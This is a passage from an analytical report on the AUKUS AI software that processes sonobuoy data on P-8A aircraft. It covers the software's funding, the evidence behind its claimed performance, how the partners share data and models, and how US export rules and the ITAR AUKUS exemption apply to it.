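Two other research budget lines could fund the work. HigherGov's *Undersea Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML)* describes a new Navy programme that received $28.6 million in fiscal 2025, its first year, and for which the Navy requested $29.3 million in 2026. The programme aims to automate the analysis of underwater sound, mainly for the Navy's undersea surveillance systems, and the summary does not mention the P-8A or AUKUS. HigherGov's *Multi-mission Maritime Aircraft (MMA)* lists a fiscal 2025 request of $39.1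 million for "Rapid Capability Insertions" on the P-8A, a label broad enough to cover almost any new software.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, has not published an assessment of the algorithms. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains articles on dozens of Navy and Marine Corps programmes, but none on the P-8A.

The US Navy tested new sonobuoy software in July 2025, the same month as Talisman Sabre. The Aviationist reported that a test squadron flew two P-8As from Hawaii on a total of four flights between 27 and 29 July. The software was MAC-E, the enhanced version of the Navy's system for finding submarines by their echoes, and nothing published connects it with AUKUS. In 2024 the Navy had also ordered AI prototypes for a tool that analysts use to review MAC-E recordings after a flight. Because the US has its own AI projects for sonobuoy data, a report of AI on a US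 P-8A would not be enough to show that the AUKUS algorithms were in service.

### Faster than human operators?

Australia has made the strongest performance claim. Captain Adam Allica said the models let crews locate and identify adversaries "more quickly than human operators could alone", and the Australian Department of Defence repeats this in its list of activities. The department does not give times or the number of trials, or describe the operators used for comparison.

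Allica's claim is almost certainly true in a narrow sense, because a computer can check every frequency from 64 buoys at once, while an operator can study only a few displays. But the software also needs to be accurate, because false alarms can make the search slower overall. Suppose that during a four-hour search it helps the crew identify the one real submarine four minutes sooner, but adds two false alarms an hour, each of which takes five minutes to dismiss. The crew would spend 40 minutes dismissing false alarms to save four, although Allica's claim would still hold for that submarine.

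A fair test would give the same recordings to crews with and without the software, then compare their times to a correct identification, missed submarines and false alarms. It would need many runs, because a poor system can do well in a short series by chance. For example, a program that misses a quarter of all submarines still has about a 6% chance of finding the target in all of ten independent runs. One flight at Talisman Sabre could show that the software works on the aircraft and that a crew can use it, but could not establish how often it is right.

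The Navy may have better evidence. HigherGov's summary of the acoustic budget line describes a programme that collects performance data from operations and uses it to improve the software. If American crews have used the AUKUS algorithms on patrol, that data could show how well the algorithms worked, though it would probably be classified.

Allica's claim also comes from inside the project, and military systems often do worse when outsiders test them. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems, and it found four effective, four partially effective and three ineffective. Over the previous nine years it rated 89 out of 167 as effective, or 53%. Most of these systems were much larger than sonobuoy software, so the rate may not apply to the algorithms, but it is still a good reason to want test results before accepting that they help crews find submarines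 faster.

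## How data, software and export rules are shared

When officials say that the AUKUS partners share sonobuoy data, they could mean any of four things:

- crews drop buoys from another country's stock;
- crews process signals from buoys that a partner has dropped;
- aircraft from different countries send each other sonobuoy data during a search;
- scientists train a model on recordings pooled from all three countries.

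A country reveals almost nothing by lending a buoy and a great deal by handing over its recordings.

### Buoys, signals and recordings

The evidence of sharing is strongest for the buoys themselves. In an account of P-8A flights at the Talisman Sabre exercise, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that Australia, New Zealand and the United States use compatible sonobuoys, so they can share stocks and supply chains. Squadron Leader Stephen Camillo, who led the Australian detachment, praised an agreement between the United States and the Australian air force and expected buoy sharing during the exercise. Under such an arrangement, an American P-8A that had used up its buoys could reload in Australia. The account does not mention British aircraft.

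Horowitz told Breaking Defense in May 2024 that the partners could "access and process" data from each other's buoys. He could have meant that crews listen to each other's buoys directly. An Australian crew within radio range could do this with an American buoy if it knew the channel, the signal format and the buoy's position. He could also have meant that the countries exchange recordings after landing. Neither method requires a link between the aircraft. The article's description of the algorithm as a way to share information between the fleets is the reporter's summary.

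No official account describes P-8As from different countries sending each other sonobuoy sound in flight, but at Talisman Sabre, crews tracked a target for several hours and then often handed it to another nation's aircraft. A handover needs only the target's position, course and speed, which fit into a few hundred bits. Sound from 32 buoys, each sampled 10,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample, would take about 5 million bits every second. The handovers are therefore good evidence that crews share their conclusions during a search, but not that they share raw sound.

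A crew that receives only a conclusion has to trust its partner's judgement, because it cannot listen to the sound or run its own software on it. It also has no recording to train with. A country in that position would get help with individual searches but would continue to depend on its partners to recognise new submarines.

The three countries built the algorithms together, but it is less clear whether they pooled their recordings. When Australian and British officials credit their partners' data, they could mean raw recordings, or only test results and labelled examples.

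The partners could also use federated learning to train a common model without exchanging recordings. Each country trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, which a central computer averages. Developers cannot listen to a partner's clips, however, so they would find it harder to spot a wrong label or a model that has learned the sound of the buoy instead of the submarine. None of the governments has said whether the project works this way.

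### Why allies guard this data

Sonobuoy data is highly sensitive even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the three AUKUS countries, Canada and New Zealand. According to Breaking Defense, this is because the data shows what a country can gather, where it has put its buoys, and what it is tracking.

A recording of a faint tonal, together with the distance to the submarine, shows how sensitive the sensor and its software are. An opponent who obtained both could estimate how close its submarines can safely come. The buoy positions show where a country searches and, over many flights, where it does not. If a P-8A laid its buoys directly in a submarine's path, an opponent could also infer that the crew probably had a tip from a satellite, a seabed sensor or a spy.

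A partner's sonobuoys could also accidentally record a British or American nuclear-armed submarine. Both countries keep these submarines at sea, and the submarines' safety depends on keeping their locations secret.

A submarine's position is of little use after a few days, but the sound of its machinery may stay much the same for years. An archive of training recordings could therefore be harder to share than a live position. A trained model reveals less than the recordings but is still worth protecting. Its list of categories shows which submarines the developers knew about, and an opponent with a copy could test sounds on it to learn which ones it misses.

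### The RAAIT arrangement and the AI Toolbox

Australia's account places the project under undersea warfare, while Britain's places it under AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* lists undersea warfare and "autonomy and artificial intelligence" as separate areas of work, so the difference is more than wording. It may simply reflect the project's need for both submarine hunters and software developers. But it makes responsibility harder to trace from outside, because questions about AI and undersea warfare may go to different officials.

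In its answer of 2 June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the RAAIT project arrangement, signed in 2024, underpins the AI work. A project arrangement is an agreement between defence ministries on how to carry out joint research. The RAAIT arrangement cannot have been the original basis for the sonobuoy project, because the partners had already demonstrated that project by December 2023. They most likely brought the existing project under RAAIT or use RAAIT for only part of it.

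An MP then asked for the arrangement's full scope. Luke Pollard replied for the UK Ministry of Defence on 10 June that it covers joint development of autonomous and AI-enabled technologies, tests of how resilient and dependable autonomous systems are, and the ability of the three forces to use such systems together. He did not mention sonobuoys, recordings or ownership.

The same British AI work includes an AUKUS AI Toolbox, which will let the partners "rapidly train, re-train and share AI models". If an Australian crew's sonobuoys recorded an unfamiliar submarine, analysts could use such a tool to retrain the model on the labelled sound and send the new version to the other two countries, which would benefit without receiving the recording. Developers have tested early versions at the British Army's Warfighting Experiment, but that is the only test the ministry names, and nothing published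 connects the Toolbox with the P-8A.

Questions of ownership also become more urgent when models are easy to share. In the May 2024 interview, Horowitz acknowledged that the partners had yet to settle who owns the data and development rights in joint technologies, what happens if one country drops out, and how each country's companies take part. The three national armaments directors, who oversee defence equipment, were meeting to work out an approach to closer collaboration.

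If Britain supplied an algorithm, the United States retrained it on American recordings, and Australia corrected its errors after a flight, Britain might want to offer the improved version to another country that flies the P-8A, but the improvement would have come from its partners' data. This problem could realistically arise with New Zealand, which also flies the aircraft. Its aircrew flew aboard Australian P-8As at Talisman Sabre, the exercise where the AI first flew on one, though it isn't known whether any New Zealander was on that flight.

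### The US licence exemption

The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) partly determine what can be shared with third countries. They control exports of military equipment, technical data and "defence services", such as an American engineer's help with a foreign sonar system. Exporters normally need a licence or another authorisation from the State Department.

In its defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered an exemption from US arms export rules for trade with Australia and Britain. The State Department first had to find that the two countries had comparable export controls, and it missed the April 2024 deadline for doing so. Its interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), brought the exemption into effect on 1 September 2024 as section 126.7 of the regulations. A final rule followed on 30 December 2025.

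In a presentation called *Export Control Changes for the AUKUS Partnership*, Johnson, Heidema and colleagues, who are officials from the three governments, reduce the exemption to three tests:

- The item must stay within the physical territory of the three countries.
- The parties must be US government bodies, registered American companies, or Australian and British "authorised users" that their governments have put forward.
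- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.

Exporters judge for themselves whether they qualify. Large deals that require notice to Congress do not qualify. Johnson and colleagues estimate that about 80% of existing commercial defence trade with the two countries, by value, does qualify.

Britain and Australia have similar arrangements for their own exports. The officials' presentation says Australia's list of excluded items mirrors the other two, but the US Department of State's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), says the three lists will not align perfectly because each is based on different national controls. An improved algorithm could therefore be exported from Britain to the United States without an individual licence but need one to go back.

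The territory test is awkward for a patrol aircraft, which does much of its work over international waters. Companies had asked the State Department to extend the exemption to AUKUS testing and operations there. The department replied that Congress had limited the exemption to the three countries' territory. In the final rule, however, the department added a separate exemption for moving equipment in support of the three countries' armed forces, which covers, for example, on-site support by contractors. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), this exemption also leaves out everything on the Excluded Technology List.

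### Could the list cover sonobuoy software?

The list excludes all items, classified or unclassified, in two paragraphs of Category XI of the US Munitions List, XI(a)(1)(i) and (ii), along with directly related technical data and defence services. Several other entries for military electronics exclude only classified items, so the broader exclusion here suggests that the State Department considers this technology especially sensitive.

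Paragraph (i) of *The United States Munitions List*, in the July 2026 version of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers "acoustic array sensing systems or acoustic array equipment capable of real-time processing". To qualify, a system must detect or survey for vessels, torpedoes or mines, do at least one further task, such as tracking or classifying them, and have one of three technical features. The P-8A's sonobuoy processing appears to meet most of this description.

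| Requirement in paragraph (i) | Sonobuoy processing with the AUKUS software |
|---|---|
| An acoustic array | Unclear: a computer can process separate buoys together, but they are not physically one array |
| Real-time processing | Met: the software ran live on an Australian P-8A |
| Detects or surveys, and also tracks, localises, classifies or identifies | Probably met: the project's Australian military lead said the models classify undersea data |
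| Multi-static capability, a frequency below 20 kHz, or a bandwidth above 10 kHz | Met: submarine tonals lie far below 20 kHz |

If a field of buoys is not an array, paragraph (ii) could still apply. It covers underwater systems with one acoustic sensor that can detect "non-biologic tonals" and locate their source. According to a note, these tonals come from man-made objects, so a system that locates only whales would not be covered. One directional buoy gives a bearing but no distance. It is legally unclear whether a bearing is enough, because paragraph (i) defines localising as finding both range and bearing, but paragraph (ii) does not define "locates".

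Both paragraphs describe equipment, but ITAR also treats software directly related to a controlled item as technical data. If the P-8A's acoustic system falls under either paragraph, the exclusion would probably cover the software that classifies the sounds it picks up. In 2024 the State Department dropped a separate exclusion for source code that had appeared in an earlier draft of the list, but code directly related to an excluded sonar system remains excluded.

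Recordings of a foreign submarine are harder to categorize under ITAR, which defines technical data largely as information required to design, build, operate or maintain a military item. Recordings used to train the algorithms arguably qualify because developers need them to build the software. Many would be classified anyway, and the rules on classified material still apply under the exemption.

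Sonobuoy processing could therefore plausibly fall under the exclusion, although none of the three governments has publicly said that it does.

### Exclusion is not a ban

An exporter of an excluded item can still apply for a licence or use another authorisation. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list made about 18% of them ineligible for the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, compared with statutory targets of 30 days for work under government agreements and 45 days for the rest.

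A wait of 16.6 days would seriously delay a model that developers retrain every week, though it matters little for hardware that takes months to build. The partners can avoid most of this delay because a single agreement can authorise a continuing exchange, so developers need not apply again for every version.

The governments may not be relying on the exemption. When a commenter asked about cooperative programmes, the US Department of State replied that the exemption applies only to transfers that use ITAR as their legal authority. A joint project between defence ministries may use a different legal authority. The governments had evidently found a legal route for the sonobuoy project by December 2023, nine months before the exemption existed.

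The exclusion probably affects companies more. The final rule describes a hypothetical case in which Australia's defence department hires an American company to advise on a classified intelligence system, using only information that Australia supplies. The company could still need an authorisation, because the United States wants to control the use of American expertise as well as American data. By the same reasoning, an American contractor might need permission to help Australian scientists retrain a sonar model on purely Australian recordings.

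If a British company builds a military product from technical data it received under the exemption, American export rules still apply when the company sends that product elsewhere. Britain would therefore need American authorisation to pass a jointly improved model to New Zealand, whoever owned the model.

### The pledge to narrow the list

The final rule of December 2025 left the Excluded Technology List unchanged, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. The State Department promised to review the list every year for the first five years. On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers supported "expeditious and practical steps to narrow the list of excluded technologies" in a statement reproduced in the Australian Naval Institute's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*, but they did not specify which entries.

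The clearest American action since then is a rule on underwater drones. The State Department issued it on 18 September, and it narrows Munitions List controls on some of these drones from 19 October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The drones belong to Category XX, so the rule does not change the list's sonar paragraphs. The department has also proposed a wider review of the Munitions List and licence exemptions, with comments due by 30 November, according to PRIA's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*. If it goes ahead, that review could cover sonar.

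A separate plan for a "general license" is unlikely to help much. Fleet White, the assistant secretary of state for political-military affairs, said on 3 December that the department hoped to create the license within about a month (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). It would approve some transfers to trusted partners, including South Korea, in advance. White compared it to an early form of the British and Australian exemption. But it is meant for lower-risk items, so it is unlikely to cover equipment for finding submarines.

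### Critics and new priorities

Critics disagree about whether the American rules are too strict or too loose. A month after the exemption began, two senior House Republicans argued that restrictions on arms exports could hinder competition with China, as Robertson (2024) reported in *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*. Two people who commented on the draft exemption opposed it because they feared unsecured trade in munitions. The State Department answered that the three countries apply shared security standards. The case for caution is strong for submarine recordings, because a leaked signature cannot be made secret again, but weaker for routine software changes shared between organisations that the governments have already vetted.

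In Britain, the House of Commons Defence Committee was more worried about political will. In its report of 28 April 2026, the committee called for leadership from the prime minister to counter "political drift" and said that progress in some areas had already fallen short (Scott, 2026, *UK defence committee warns on AUKUS commitment, calls for renewed impetus*). Its warnings about investment concerned key infrastructure rather than software. Still, drift explains Britain's slow progress with the P-8A algorithms at least as well as export law does. British scientists supplied algorithms for the first reported test, so Britain did not need an American licence to use them, though it might need one for versions that the United States has since improved.

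The ministers had already promised to concentrate on delivery. The Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) records that in December 2025 they discussed speeding up Pillar II with a focus on "near-term warfighting objectives". The sonobuoy software fits that aim well because it runs on aircraft the three countries already own. However, the ministers chose payloads and supporting systems for underwater drones as their first "signature project", with delivery to start in 2027.

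This choice partly addresses the complaint, mentioned in Mondaq's *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, that Pillar II has moved more slowly than the submarine programme. Unlike the 2023 sonobuoy announcement, it came with a delivery year that outsiders can check. The drones are also supposed to strengthen anti-submarine warfare, and any that carry hydrophones will need software to distinguish submarines from other sounds. The partners could adapt the P-8A algorithms for this, but they have not announced a plan to do so.
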